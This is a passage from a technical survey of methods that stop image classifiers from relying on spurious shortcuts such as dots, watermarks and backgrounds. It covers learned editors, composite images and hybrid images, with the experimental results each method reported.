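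Viewmaker networks edit each image with random changes within a fixed limit, so different copies lose different content. *Feature Dropout* (2022) reports that these edits damage features needed for later tasks, yet networks trained on the edited images often do better on those tasks than networks trained with expert-designed alterations. It suggests that losing a feature only some of the time may lead a network to learn many features well instead of relying on the easiest.

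### An editor for ordinary classification

In ordinary classification the shortcut predicts the very label that the classifier has to give, so the editor has to get rid of it. Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, split the lens into two U-Nets for this purpose. An attention network A decides where to edit, and a replacement network R decides what to put there. They combine with the original image I as

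I′ = A·R + (1 − A)·I.

A has a value for each pixel. A value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, 1 replaces it completely, and values in between blend the original with the replacement. R has the larger capacity because generating a plausible background is harder than finding a dot.

The classifier minimises its cross-entropy on I′, and the lens maximises the same cross-entropy minus λ times the penalty

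L_repr = max(ρ, mean(A)) − ρ.

The penalty is zero if the mask covers at most a fraction ρ of the image, and above that it is λ times the excess. The CIFAR-10 experiments used ρ = 2.5% and λ = 15, so the lens could repaint about 26 of the 1,024 pixels without penalty. Masking 5% of the image gives a penalty of 15 × 0.025 = 0.375, and masking all of it gives 15 × 0.975 ≈ 14.6.

Blanking every image would raise a fully adapted classifier's loss only to 2.30, like the grey image in the previous section, and the penalty on the lens would far outweigh that gain. Masking 10% of each image, however, adds a penalty of only about 1.1, which the gain in classifier loss would outweigh if the mask made the object unrecognisable. The penalty therefore discourages large edits but does not rule out every harmful one.

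Müller and colleagues tested the method with four planted shortcuts. In CIFAR-10, the colour or the position of a dot matched the class. The other two shortcuts were a logo and a text watermark across the whole picture, each added to greyscale ImageNet photographs of geese and pelicans. They allowed ρ = 5% for the logo and 10% for the watermark. The test images had no shortcuts, and each figure is the mean of three runs with a 95% confidence interval.

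| Images | Shortcut in training | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 75.1 ± 2.4% | 76.7 ± 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour of dot | 28.5 ± 0.9% | 70.5 ± 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Position of dot | 41.9 ± 7.0% | 69.0 ± 3.2% |
| Geese and pelicans | None | 78.9 ± 1.1% | 76.1 ± 2.8% |
| Geese and pelicans | Logo | 51.9 ± 2.0% | 74.1 ± 9.0% |
| Geese and pelicans | Watermark | 52.4 ± 1.4% | 61.0 ± 5.2% |

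The lens adapted its edits to the shortcut. When the dot's colour predicted the class, the lens only recoloured the dot. When the dot's position predicted the class, recolouring would not have helped, so the lens painted over the dot with an approximation of the background.

The watermark result is much weaker than the others. With two classes, guessing gives about 50% accuracy, so the lens recovered roughly a third of the accuracy lost to the watermark. The logo result is good on average but varies widely between runs.

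Müller and colleagues conclude that the lens does no harm when there is no shortcut to remove. For the geese and pelicans, accuracy without a shortcut fell by 2.8 points. The confidence intervals overlap, but three runs are too few to rule out a real loss.

### Choosing the free fraction

Müller and colleagues also varied ρ for the dot whose position matched the class. Accuracy on clean images peaked at about ρ = 2.5%, roughly the share of the image that the dot covers. At much higher values, the lens changed too much of each image, and the classifier did poorly on unedited ones.

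So the best edit budget was about the size of the shortcut, as expected from the patch and object example in the previous section. But finding the peak required images known to be free of the shortcut. Someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is and has no clean images cannot plot this curve. They cannot use ordinary validation accuracy instead, because a classifier that still uses the dot scores well on images that contain the dot.

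### Oscillation during training

Training can also oscillate. Once the lens removes the dots, the classifier stops relying on them, and hiding them no longer raises the loss. The lens then leaves the dots in place, and the classifier starts using them again. Müller and colleagues saw this in their experiments and reduced it by also passing an unedited copy of each image to the classifier. The classifier then keeps using the dots, so hiding them still raises the loss and the lens continues to remove them.

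This remedy trains the classifier partly on unedited images, so the classifier learns that a blue dot means "car". It could then mistake a photograph of a frog with a blue dot for a car unless the lens removed the dot first. The tests could not reveal this problem because their images had no dots. The coloured-digit tests described earlier, where the colours appear on the wrong digits, would detect it.

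### Chest X-rays without a clean test set

Müller and colleagues used chest X-rays labelled healthy, COVID-19 or pneumonia as their real dataset. Many of these images have text, markers or medical equipment in the corners, which can act as shortcuts if, for example, different hospitals supplied different classes. The lens could change only 0.25% of each image without penalty.

The researchers had no shortcut-free version of the test set, so they could not measure whether accuracy improved. Instead they used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that most affect a classifier's prediction. Without the lens, the heat maps mostly highlighted the corners, especially areas with text. With the lens, they highlighted more relevant areas, including the lungs, and text and markers were gone from the edited images.

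This is evidence that the classifier relied less on the corner text. It does not show that the classifier had learned to recognise disease, because a heat map shows only where a cue is, and a difference in contrast between two hospitals' scanners would also appear over the lungs. Müller and colleagues note that earlier classifiers trained on pooled medical images had used cues such as scanner type and patient position. A budget of 0.25% does not help against such cues.

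### Why global shortcuts are harder

Both lenses suit shortcuts that a small total change can remove. Minderer and colleagues' squared penalty favours faint changes spread over a wide area, as the faint watermark in the previous section showed. *Viewmaker Networks* (2020), which introduced the random editing networks mentioned above, instead limits the sum of absolute changes, so changing 10 pixel values by 0.5 each counts the same as changing 100 values by 0.05 each.

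Faint changes add up over a whole image. Shifting every colour value of a 224 by 224 image by 0.05 adds about 376 to the squared distance, about the same as changing 500 pixels, or 1% of the image, by 0.5 in each channel. Doubling the shift quadruples the penalty. Minderer and colleagues found that their lens could replace some of the hand-designed alterations for the relative patch task, such as randomly dropping colour, but not standardising the colours of each patch. They think this was probably because of the penalty for shifting the colour of the whole image. In the Exemplar task, however, the lens did make such shifts, so a high penalty does not prevent them if they make the task hard enough.

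Müller and colleagues' mask behaves similarly. A value of 0.025 at every pixel averages 2.5% and incurs no penalty, but it moves each pixel only a fortieth of the way towards its replacement. That might hide a very faint tint but not a strong one.

A background is even harder to remove. If it fills 75% of the image, replacing it with ρ = 2.5% and λ = 15 incurs a penalty of 10.9, several times the loss that even a blank image would cause. Raising ρ to 75% removes this penalty, but the lens can then erase the object instead, which fills the other 25%, without penalty. Müller and colleagues leave backgrounds and lighting to future work.

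A lens that removes only small shortcuts can make a remaining global shortcut more harmful. Alavi built a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, in which the background matched the class in 95% of training images and the watermark matched it in 90%. A program then added or removed the watermark at random, without changing the bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 85.8%, because the hardest images were those where both cues were misleading. But where only the background was misleading, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.2%, because the watermark had been helping the classifier get these images right.

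### Learned editors since 2025

Recent methods change the limit on the editor or what it can do. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) scores how much each image region contributes to a classifier's decision, finds compact regions that change that decision, and builds counterfactual training images from them. It uses no adversarial editor, but it still relies on the shortcut being confined to a small area.

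Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, restrict the kind of edit instead of its area. They work with "unlearnable" datasets, whose owners have added imperceptible patterns to every image as deliberate shortcuts, so that a network trained on the images without permission learns little else. The editor can only combine up to 18 standard operations, such as shearing, blurring and conversion to greyscale, and it learns combinations that raise the loss of a classifier already trained on the protected images. Blurring affects every pixel but usually leaves the object recognisable, so this approach can deal with patterns that cover the whole image.

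The editor's training loss also includes a penalty on pixel differences and a penalty on differences in the features of a network trained on ImageNet. The second is meant to protect the object's content. Minderer and colleagues had considered such a penalty but pointed out that it usually requires a network trained with human labels, which self-supervised learning is supposed to avoid.

On CIFAR-10 images protected by one method, classifiers trained with the learned edits reached 80.0% accuracy on clean images, against 77.3% with random combinations of the same operations. For a second method the figures were 85.9% and 80.3%. Ordinary training with the learned edits left accuracy at about 25%, so Dang and colleagues generated several edited versions of each image early in training and kept the one with the highest loss. When they applied edits learned on one kind of protection to others,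 random combinations did better on two of them. They conclude that the editor had specialised in the shortcut it trained on.

Alavi tested a freer editor, called CSI, that uses a mask to blend each image with parts of another image or with a recoloured version of itself. A small penalty limits the area of the mask, and an edit passes only if CLIP gives the original class a probability of at least 0.5. The test images were cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 with four planted shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint striped pattern. Each shortcut matched the class 95% of the time. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 0%, and exact edits that randomised all four shortcuts gave 70.9%.

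With CSI it stayed at 0%. In the first round of training, the accepted edits replaced 70 to 99% of the image with nearly the same stripes and green texture every time, and the animal was gone. CLIP still gave many of these images a probability of 0.53 to 0.60 for the correct class. Its only options were "cat" and "dog", so one of them can easily get more than half the probability even if the picture shows neither. Over the whole experiment, CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that had destroyed or altered the animal.

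Replacing CLIP with a check against the known content of each image stopped the damage, but at most one edit in 1,000 passed in each run, which left almost nothing to train on. On the birds with backgrounds and watermarks, the penalty on the mask roughly cancelled the gain from a full background swap. The editor never found the swap, even without the penalty. CSI differs from Müller and colleagues' lens in its edits, training and checks, so this does not contradict their results with dots and logos. It does suggest that letting an editor change more of the image is not enough to lead it to global shortcuts.

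One variant of CSI could change every pixel, but each by no more than 0.25. Alavi reports that only this variant found edits that changed a shortcut and rarely damaged the animal. These edits altered the tint and the striped pattern, the two faint shortcuts that cover the whole image. The variant stopped after one round, and worst-group accuracy was still 0%.

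## Composite images built from a known object and background

An edit budget does not protect the object when the background is large. A person can protect it by marking the part of the picture that makes the label correct, for example by drawing a box around a bird. A program can then change everything outside the box, however large that area is.

### Three generators and one fixed formula

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, divide an image into three parts: the shape of the object, its texture and the background. A separate generator network produces each part. The shape generator outputs a mask m, with values near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere. The texture generator fills a whole picture f with the object's surface, and the background generator paints a scene b without the object. A fixed formula then combines them at every pixel:

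x = m·f + (1 − m)·b.

Müller and colleagues blend images in the same way, but their mask marks the edit, whereas m marks the object.

Each of the three generators receives random noise and a class label. If the three labels differ, the result might be an ostrich shape with a strawberry texture on a diving background. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow a billion combinations of labels.

On coloured digits, the formula separates shape from colour. The outline of a red 3 comes from m and its colour from f, so taking f from a green class produces a green 3 with the same outline. Limiting the edited area could not separate the two cues, because they occupy the same pixels.

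A generator that only imitates its training data would not produce a green 3 either. Sauer and Geiger trained a β-VAE, a standard network for splitting images into separate factors, on coloured digits. Changing any one of its codes changed colour and shape together, because the two had never varied separately in the data. Their own method separates the factors using the fixed formula and a loss for each generator.

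For ImageNet, all three generators start as copies of BigGAN, a pretrained network that generates a picture of any ImageNet class. During training they receive the same label and noise, and a reconstruction loss compares their composite with BigGAN's picture for that input. The shape loss pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1 and keeps the average between 0.1 and 0.9. The texture loss compares the texture generator's output with a grid of 36 small patches cut from the area where the mask is strongest. The patches contain fur or feathers but no outline of the animal. The background loss uses a pretrained network that detects the most prominent object in a picture, and the loss falls as the network detects less. During training, the object shrinks and disappears from the background.

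### Mask collapse

The reconstruction loss has an unwanted solution in which one generator draws the whole image. If the mask is 1 everywhere, the formula reduces to x = f, and the texture generator can reproduce BigGAN's picture by itself. If the mask is 0 everywhere, the background generator can do the same. The composite looks excellent, but the other parts of the model have no effect on it. An image with the shape label "cat" and the texture label "elephant" would then show an ordinary elephant, and a classifier trained on it would learn to label elephants as cats.

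Sauer and Geiger produced this *mask collapse* by switching off one loss at a time. The average mask value went to 0.9 without the texture loss and to 0.1 without the background loss. These are the two limits set by the shape loss, so limiting the mask's size did not prevent collapse alone.

The Inception score, which rates generated images by how recognisable and varied they are, does not detect this collapse. It was 198.4 and 195.6 in the two collapsed runs, close to BigGAN's own 202.9, but only 130.2 with all the losses switched on. Sauer and Geiger therefore also monitor the average mask value, which was about 0.3 in the successful run. Without the shape loss, however, the average still looked normal at 0.2, even though the masks covered only part of the object and mixed its texture with the background.

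### Training a classifier on one part

Each generated training image has three labels drawn at random, one each for shape, texture and background, and the classifier has to predict one of them. If it has to predict the shape label, the texture and background don't help. Sauer and Geiger tested this on three versions of MNIST. In the first, the colour of the digit matches its class, and in the second, the background colour does too. The third, Wildlife MNIST, replaces the colours with striped textures for the digits and veined textures for the backgrounds. In the test images, only the shape matches the label.

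| Training | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| With ordinary generated images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| With counterfactual images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The ordinary generated images, which keep the usual pairing of colour and digit, hardly helped, so the gain came from the new combinations rather than from having more images. On two of the datasets, training on these combinations slightly lowered accuracy on images with the usual pairings, from 100% to 97.4% on double-coloured MNIST and from 100% to 99.2% on Wildlife MNIST.

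Invariant risk minimisation scored 78.9% on double-coloured digits and 76.8% on Wildlife MNIST with five environments to compare. With only two, it scored 11.3% on Wildlife MNIST. The comparison with Sauer and Geiger's method is uneven, because invariant risk minimisation has to identify which cue is stable, whereas Sauer and Geiger specify that it is shape.

They also show how to drop that assumption when labelled environments are available. They trained one classifier for each part on the generated double-coloured digits, then tested all three classifiers in environments where the match between colour and label ranged from 90% to 100%. The shape classifier's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the background classifier's rose from 82.5% to 90.2% as the match strengthened. Shape was therefore the stable cue, even though the background classifier was more accurate in two of the three environments.

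### The background gap

Objects in photographs are harder to recolour cleanly than digits, so photographs need a different test. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9 from ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. A program cuts out the object and pastes it onto the background of another image. In the Mixed-Same test set the new background comes from the same class, and in Mixed-Rand it comes from a class chosen at random. The *background gap* is a classifier's accuracy on Mixed-Same minus its accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

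Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which can lower accuracy on their own. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both contain these marks, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, largely cancels their effect. In Sauer and Geiger's tests, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 95.6% on the original images, 86.2% on Mixed-Same and 78.9% on Mixed-Rand. The background gap was therefore 7.3 points, while comparing Mixed-Rand with the originals would have overstated the effect of random backgrounds at 16.7 points. Wang and Lu still use these two test sets, and pair the images so that each pair shows the same object at the same position and size.

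Backgrounds alone are quite informative. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on images with the object removed, and these networks classified about 40 to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. More accurate ImageNet models tended to have smaller background gaps, but they were also better at classifying images from the background alone.

### What the generated images cost on ImageNet

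To use generated images on ImageNet, Sauer and Geiger gave a ResNet-50 three output layers, one each for shape, texture and background. Half of every training batch was generated images, on which each layer learned to predict the label of its own part. The other half was real photographs, on which the network averaged the three outputs. Top-1 accuracy on photographs fell from 76.1% to 74.0%.

The three outputs learned to use different cues. Shape bias measures how strongly a classifier favours shape over texture, using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. It was 54.8% for the shape output, 16.7% for the texture output and 21.4% for the ordinary network.

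On ImageNet-9, the method roughly halved the background gap:

| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| ImageNet and counterfactuals | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |
| Random backgrounds only | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 |

The accuracy gap shrank by 4.0 points, mostly because the classifier did worse where the background had helped it. Its accuracy fell by 2.8 points on images with backgrounds of the right class and rose by only 1.2 points on images with random backgrounds, which had misled it.

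Training only on random backgrounds almost closed the gap, but accuracy on the original images fell to 73.3%. Sauer and Geiger suggest that this may be due to the smaller training set, since ImageNet-9 has only about 45,000 training images. Results from Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, support this. Their similar network, trained on the unaltered ImageNet-9 images, reached only 82.0% on the originals and 51.5% on Mixed-Rand. On this rough comparison, training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on the original images by about 9 points and raised it on Mixed-Rand by about 20. Xiao and colleagues found a gain of 17.3 points on Mixed-Rand in their own comparison.

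### Removing the object as well as the background

Chang and colleagues edit real photographs instead of generating new ones, making two kinds of image from each. The first keeps the object and alters the background, so the label stays the same. The second keeps the background and replaces the object with filler, so the label no longer applies. They call the second kind counterfactual, although most counterfactual images used for training preserve the object.

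An image of an empty lake has no correct class in a dataset of birds, so the classifier learns only that the old label is wrong. The loss on such an image is

−log(1 − p_y),

where p_y is the probability the classifier gives to the original class. If it still calls the empty lake a waterbird with probability 0.9, the loss is 2.30. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 0.11. Chang and colleagues also tried training the classifier to spread its prediction evenly over all the classes, but this worked poorly.

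The filler can be plain grey, random noise, the region's own pixels shuffled, or tiled copies of a rectangle of background. It can also come from an inpainting network, which generates a plausible continuation of the surrounding scene. For backgrounds, they used noise, shuffled pixels, another image's background or a small adversarial change. On ImageNet-9, they altered backgrounds up to the exact outline of the object but removed objects in rectangular boxes, because a bird-shaped patch of filler would still show that the object was a bird.

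The table shows some of their results on ImageNet-9. The last column is the difference between the two mixed sets.

| Images added in training | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 71.0% | 51.5% | 19.5 |
| Object replaced by tiles | 81.9% | 58.8% | 46.5% | 12.3 |
| Object inpainted | 80.5% | 68.7% | 53.3% | 15.4 |
| Background shuffled | 83.5% | 73.8% | 57.1% | 16.7 |
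| Object inpainted, background shuffled | 81.2% | 71.5% | 58.2% | 13.3 |

Tiles gave the smallest gap and the worst accuracy on both mixed sets, so a small gap can simply mean that a classifier has become worse overall. Shuffling the background raised accuracy on all the test sets, including the originals. Chang and colleagues think shuffling helps because it gives the network more images of each object to learn from.

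On Waterbirds, combining inpainted objects with noise backgrounds raised accuracy on birds with the unusual background from 76.1% to 89.6%, while accuracy on the usual pairings fell from 98.4% to 94.8%. The choice of filler again mattered, as replacing the bird with its own shuffled pixels lowered accuracy on the unusual pairings to 71.7%.

The gains were smaller on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, where the classifier had to recognise animals at locations absent from the training data. The best pair of edits raised the area under the ROC curve (50% for guessing) from 70.2% to 72.3%. Penalising the classifier's sensitivity to pixels outside the box gave 72.2% without any edited images, and combining this penalty with tiled filler gave 74.0%.

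Chang and colleagues also found only a weak link between how much a classifier's heat maps concentrate on the object and how accurate it is on unusual backgrounds. On Waterbirds, a very strong penalty moved the heat maps furthest onto the birds, but accuracy on the unusual pairings fell to 72.4%, below that of ordinary training. This is another reason for caution about Müller and colleagues' chest X-ray results, which relied mainly on heat maps.

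### Edit marks as new shortcuts

An edit can leave a mark that predicts the label as well as the old shortcut did. Even a plain rectangle may carry some information, because its size reflects the size of the object. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on cut-out objects against black, then tested it on images in which a filled rectangle hid the object. The network scored about 23%, twice the rate expected from guessing, and they attributed this to the size of the rectangles.

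*Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) deals with the same problem in recognising individual jaguars. Cutting out the animal leaves a jaguar-shaped hole, so a model tested on the rest of the image can still use the animal's outline. The paper fills the hole using FLUX.1-Fill, an image generator, and repeats the test with three random fills.

Xiao and colleagues avoided inpainting networks because such a network might have learned that insects often sit on flowers, and would then paint an insect into the hole left by the removed object. *Corner Cases* (2025) widened each hole slightly before filling it, to avoid leaving the object's edge behind, but the filled ImageNet backgrounds still contained cues that helped a model predict their labels.

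*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) describes SPIRE, a method that adds and removes whole objects and controls how often the marks left by editing occur with each label. Its main example is a classifier that detects tennis rackets in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with an outline around each object. The classifier found 86.6% of the rackets in images with people and only 41.2% in images without. Covering the people changed its answer in 63% of the images that contained both a person and a racket.

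SPIRE tries to make sure that half of the images with any given kind of edit mark contain a racket, because the classifier could otherwise learn to detect the marks. If the only images added were racket images with the people covered by grey boxes, for example, every grey box in the training set would come with a racket.

Suppose that, of 200 training images, 100 contain a person, 100 contain a racket, and 90 contain both. SPIRE makes 40 edited copies in each of four ways. It removes either the person or the racket from images with both, and adds one or the other to images with neither.

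| Image contains | Original | After removing an object | After adding an object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

A person is now equally likely to appear in images with and without a racket. Of the 80 images with a grey box, 40 contain a racket, as do 40 of the 80 with a pasted object, so neither type of edit helps to predict the label.

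This does not work when two objects rarely appear together, such as ties and cats. The dataset then needs more images with both objects and more with neither. SPIRE can create images with both only by pasting an object in, and images with neither only by taking one out, which leaves a grey box. Every image with a pasted object therefore contains a tie, and no image with a grey box does, so the edits balance the objects but create two new cues. In controlled tests with such pairs, SPIRE still improved accuracy on balanced data when the negative correlation was strong. Plumb and colleagues measured this on unedited photographs, so a classifier could not have scored well by detecting pasted objects or grey boxes.

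On the full COCO dataset, the improvement was modest. SPIRE searched about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the classifier's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Hiding an object typically changed the answer about 8% of the time, so the grey boxes used to hide objects are unlikely to explain these cases on their own. Average precision measures how well the classifier ranks images with the object above those without it. After retraining, it rose from 46.2% to 47.3% on balanced data and fell from 64.1% to 63.7% on ordinary data.

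Realistic filler made little difference to SPIRE's accuracy. In a preliminary test on one pair of objects, retraining only the last layer of the network gave 70.4% accuracy with grey boxes and 70.2% with inpainting.

### Real objects on real backgrounds

Newer methods use pretrained networks to cut out the object and fill the hole it leaves, then paste real objects onto real backgrounds. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) applies this to all of ImageNet. A segmentation model uses the class name to propose up to three masks for each photograph, and an inpainting model fills the hole left by each mask. During training, the program pastes each object at a random position on one of the filled backgrounds, varies its size, and blurs its edges slightly to hide the cut.

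To choose the best mask, six trained classifiers rate both halves. A high score requires that they recognise the class from the object alone and not from the filled background:

score = log p_c(object) + log(1 − p_c) + size term,

where p_c is the average probability for the correct class. If the object scores 0.9 and the background 0.1, the first two terms add up to −0.21. If too small a mask leaves part of the animal behind and the background scores 0.5, they add up to −0.80. This check has a possible weakness. If the six classifiers themselves use water to recognise fish, the score may favour a mask that takes some of the water along with the fish. The size term, which discourages large masks, limits this only partly.

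The method caused almost no measured loss of ordinary accuracy. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 78.3% to 78.8%, whereas Sauer and Geiger's network lost 2.1 points. Across ten networks, the change ranged from −0.1 to +4.5 points, and it reached +6.0 for one network trained with few other image alterations. On standard tests with unusual images, Nauen and colleagues report gains of roughly 2 to 19 points. Some of this improvement may be unrelated to backgrounds, because the method also varies the size and position of the objects. Preparing the images took just under 30 hours on one machine, about twice the time needed to train a medium-sized network, but it only has to be done once.

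Roder and Schweighofer train their own object detector for images that general-purpose segmentation models may handle badly, such as industrial or scientific ones. People mark which patches belong to the object in a few hundred images, and the detector learns from these labels to find the object in the rest. For Waterbirds, 287 images were enough. Their method, AutoBackSwap, then pastes each bird onto a background chosen at random from either class.

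AutoBackSwap worked even when the training set contained no counterexamples. Its worst-group accuracy was 92.2%, against 79.1% for the next best method, that of Chang and colleagues. With counterexamples, AutoBackSwap again had the highest worst-group accuracy, but Chang and colleagues' method had the highest overall accuracy, 0.7 points above AutoBackSwap's. These figures do not measure the loss of accuracy on ordinary images, because half of the Waterbirds test images show a bird on the unusual background.

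The quality of the filler usually mattered little, and even scrambled pixels could give strong results. This is probably because AutoBackSwap chooses the background independently of the bird, so the filler does not predict the label. Chang and colleagues' method, by contrast, always labels an image "not this class" when filler replaces the object.

### Where a declared split fails

All of these methods need a boundary between what counts as evidence and what does not. Sauer and Geiger say that medical images can lack a clear boundary. Pneumonia on a chest X-ray can appear as a diffuse change across the lungs, where differences between scanners also show up. Methods that learn the parts, as some hybrids do, don't need a person to draw the boundary.

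Specifying which part of an image to remove can be easier than specifying what to keep. Plumb and colleagues used SPIRE on photographs of skin lesions in which brightly coloured stickers were a cue for whether a lesion was benign. They grouped image regions by colour and labelled each group as sticker or not, and this method found 86.7% of the stickers. Average precision on balanced data rose from 71.0% to 76.4%. Too few malignant lesions had stickers for a proper test, so part of this evaluation relied on edited images.

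Sauer and Geiger's formula has one mask and one texture, so it cannot represent a person holding a racket as two separate objects. SPIRE can, but it needs an outline or some other way to locate each object. It also needs edits that can change the label. Plumb and colleagues trained a classifier to tell runways from streets, with aeroplanes as the shortcut, but changing a few objects cannot turn a runway into a street. SPIRE could only remove planes where they appeared and add them where they did not, so grey boxes came to predict "runway" as strongly as planes had before. Even so, average precision on balanced data rose from 48.9% to 83.2%, though on ordinary data it fell from 95.0% to 92.8%.

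An aeroplane is also real evidence of a runway, so a classifier that ignores planes loses useful information. Many other backgrounds are informative in the same way. Xiao and colleagues estimate that ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet-9 need the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. This may be an overestimate, because it compares original photographs with pasted ones, and the pasting could cause some of the errors. People also use context, as the paper points out, especially when an object is blurred or distorted. If a grey shape on the horizon could be a ship or a lorry, the surrounding sea is the best evidence available, and randomising the backgrounds teaches a classifier to disregard it.

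Finally, swapping the background does not remove a shortcut that lies inside the declared object, such as the colour of a red 3. Chang and colleagues suggest generating digits in random colours for such cases, but this requires someone to know that colour is the problem.

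## Hybrid images that join one image's content to another's shortcut

Most methods that make hybrid images train a classifier to rely on the easiest cue and treat whatever cue it uses as the shortcut, so no one has to name the shortcut.

### A classifier trained to take the easy cue

Nam and colleagues train their colour detector with *generalised cross-entropy*,

GCE(p) = (1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability the classifier gives to the labelled class and q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. At q = 1 it is 1 − p. Its gradient is p^q times the gradient of cross-entropy, so images that the classifier already gets right count for relatively more.

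Suppose a classifier has begun to rely on colour and gives the label "3" a probability of 0.9 for a red 3 and 0.01 for a green 3. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the score for "3" has size 1 − p, which is 0.10 for the red digit and 0.99 for the green one, about ten times as large. With generalised cross-entropy at q = 0.7, the sizes are 0.093 and 0.039. The red 3's gradient is now more than twice as large as the green 3's, so training does little to teach the classifier shape. At the start of training, when every class gets a probability of about 0.1, the loss favours neither image. The classifier learns colour first because it is easier to learn, and the loss then reinforces its reliance on colour.

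Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, designed the loss to make networks ignore wrong labels. It works here because a network that has learned only colour cannot distinguish a green 3 from a mislabelled 7. They also explain why q should not be too large. With a loss equivalent to q = 1, a network took up to 2,000 passes through the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 to reach 38.3% accuracy, whereas with cross-entropy it reached 39.9% after seven passes.

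*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) reports the same behaviour on X-rays whose source largely predicted whether the patient had pneumonia. With generalised cross-entropy, the network quickly fitted the typical images, while its loss on the counterexamples stayed much higher. This gap does not last indefinitely, because deliberately biased classifiers tend to memorise the counterexamples within very few passes through the data, according to *Diffusing DeBias* (2025).

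### BiaSwap

Kim, Lee and Choo (2021), in *BiaSwap*, use a biased classifier both to sort the training images and to choose what to transfer between them. For sorting, each image gets the score

score = |c − m|,

where c is 1 if the classifier's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and m is the highest probability it gives to any class. A red 3 that it labels "3" with probability 0.99 scores 0.01. A green 3 that it labels "7" with probability 0.95 scores 0.95. Images above the average score count as counterexamples.

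Most images score close to zero, so the threshold is low, at 0.036 for the coloured digits and 0.008 for a set of faces. A face image counts as a "counterexample" even if the model classifies it correctly, when it does so with less than 99.2% confidence. Averaged over the two groups, the sorting put 92.1% of the digit images but only 70.6% of the face images in the correct group, compared with 50% for random sorting.

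Next, an autoencoder splits each image into a content code and a style code, a process called *disentanglement*, and a generator turns a pair of codes back into an image. To make a hybrid, the generator combines the content code of a typical image with the style code of a counterexample. A reconstruction loss helps the codes retain the information needed to reconstruct their images, and a second network, trained to tell generated images from real ones, helps make the hybrids look realistic.

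A further network compares small patches of the hybrid with patches of the counterexample, which forces the hybrid to take on its style. Random patches would transfer the overall style. BiaSwap instead samples more patches from regions that the biased classifier relies on, using a class activation map:

I(u,v) = Σ_k w_k f_k(u,v).

Here f_k(u,v) is the strength of the classifier's k-th feature at position (u,v), and w_k is the weight of that feature for the given class. A higher value on the map makes the program more likely to sample a patch there. But the map only restricts where the transfer happens, not which property is transferred. On the digits it highlights the coloured stroke, which also carries the shape, and on the faces it highlights the face, which shows both age and gender. Changing the colour while keeping the shape depends on how the autoencoder separates content from style.

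Finally, BiaSwap trains a new classifier on the original images and the hybrids with ordinary cross-entropy. When 0.5% of the coloured digits were counterexamples, this raised accuracy on randomly coloured test digits from 32.7% to 85.8%, compared with 61.6% for Learning from Failure. On digits in their usual colours, BiaSwap kept 98.5% accuracy, while Learning from Failure dropped to 72.9%.

Telling young people from old in the face images was harder than the digit task. In training, 99% of the images showed young women or old men. Hybrid images raised accuracy on young men and old women from 51.0% to 58.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Without the activation map to choose the patches, accuracy was 51.2%, so the map accounted for nearly all of the gain. On the digits, the map added less than two percentage points.

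Kim and colleagues also tried restyling the training images with unrelated pictures, an earlier remedy for networks that rely on texture. On the digits, this lowered accuracy from 48.8% to 40.8%. Restyling removed too much from an image of an 8, which turned pink and lost its shape, and too little from a face, which kept its gender.

### Swapping codes without making an image

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, first tested whether a network needs frequent counterexamples or varied ones. They filled half of every training batch with counterexamples from a pool of about 500 coloured digits, and accuracy reached 67.2%. With a pool of about 2,400 but only about two counterexamples in each batch of 256, accuracy reached 78.0%. Variety mattered more than frequency, and most of the variety in a biased dataset is in the typical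 images.

To use that variety, they train two encoders, one for a content code z and one for a shortcut code b. Each encoder has its own classifier, and both classifiers receive both codes. They train the shortcut classifier with generalised cross-entropy and the content classifier with cross-entropy weighted by W, the formula from Learning from Failure that gives likely counterexamples more weight. Each classifier's loss updates only its own encoder.

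After 10,000 training steps, the program starts shuffling the shortcut codes within each batch. The content code of a red 3 might then meet the shortcut code b′ of a green 7. The two networks train on this pair with the additional loss

W · CE(content classifier(z, b′), 3) + λ · GCE(shortcut classifier(z, b′), 7),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The content classifier has to answer "3" and the shortcut classifier "7", the label of the image that supplied the shortcut.

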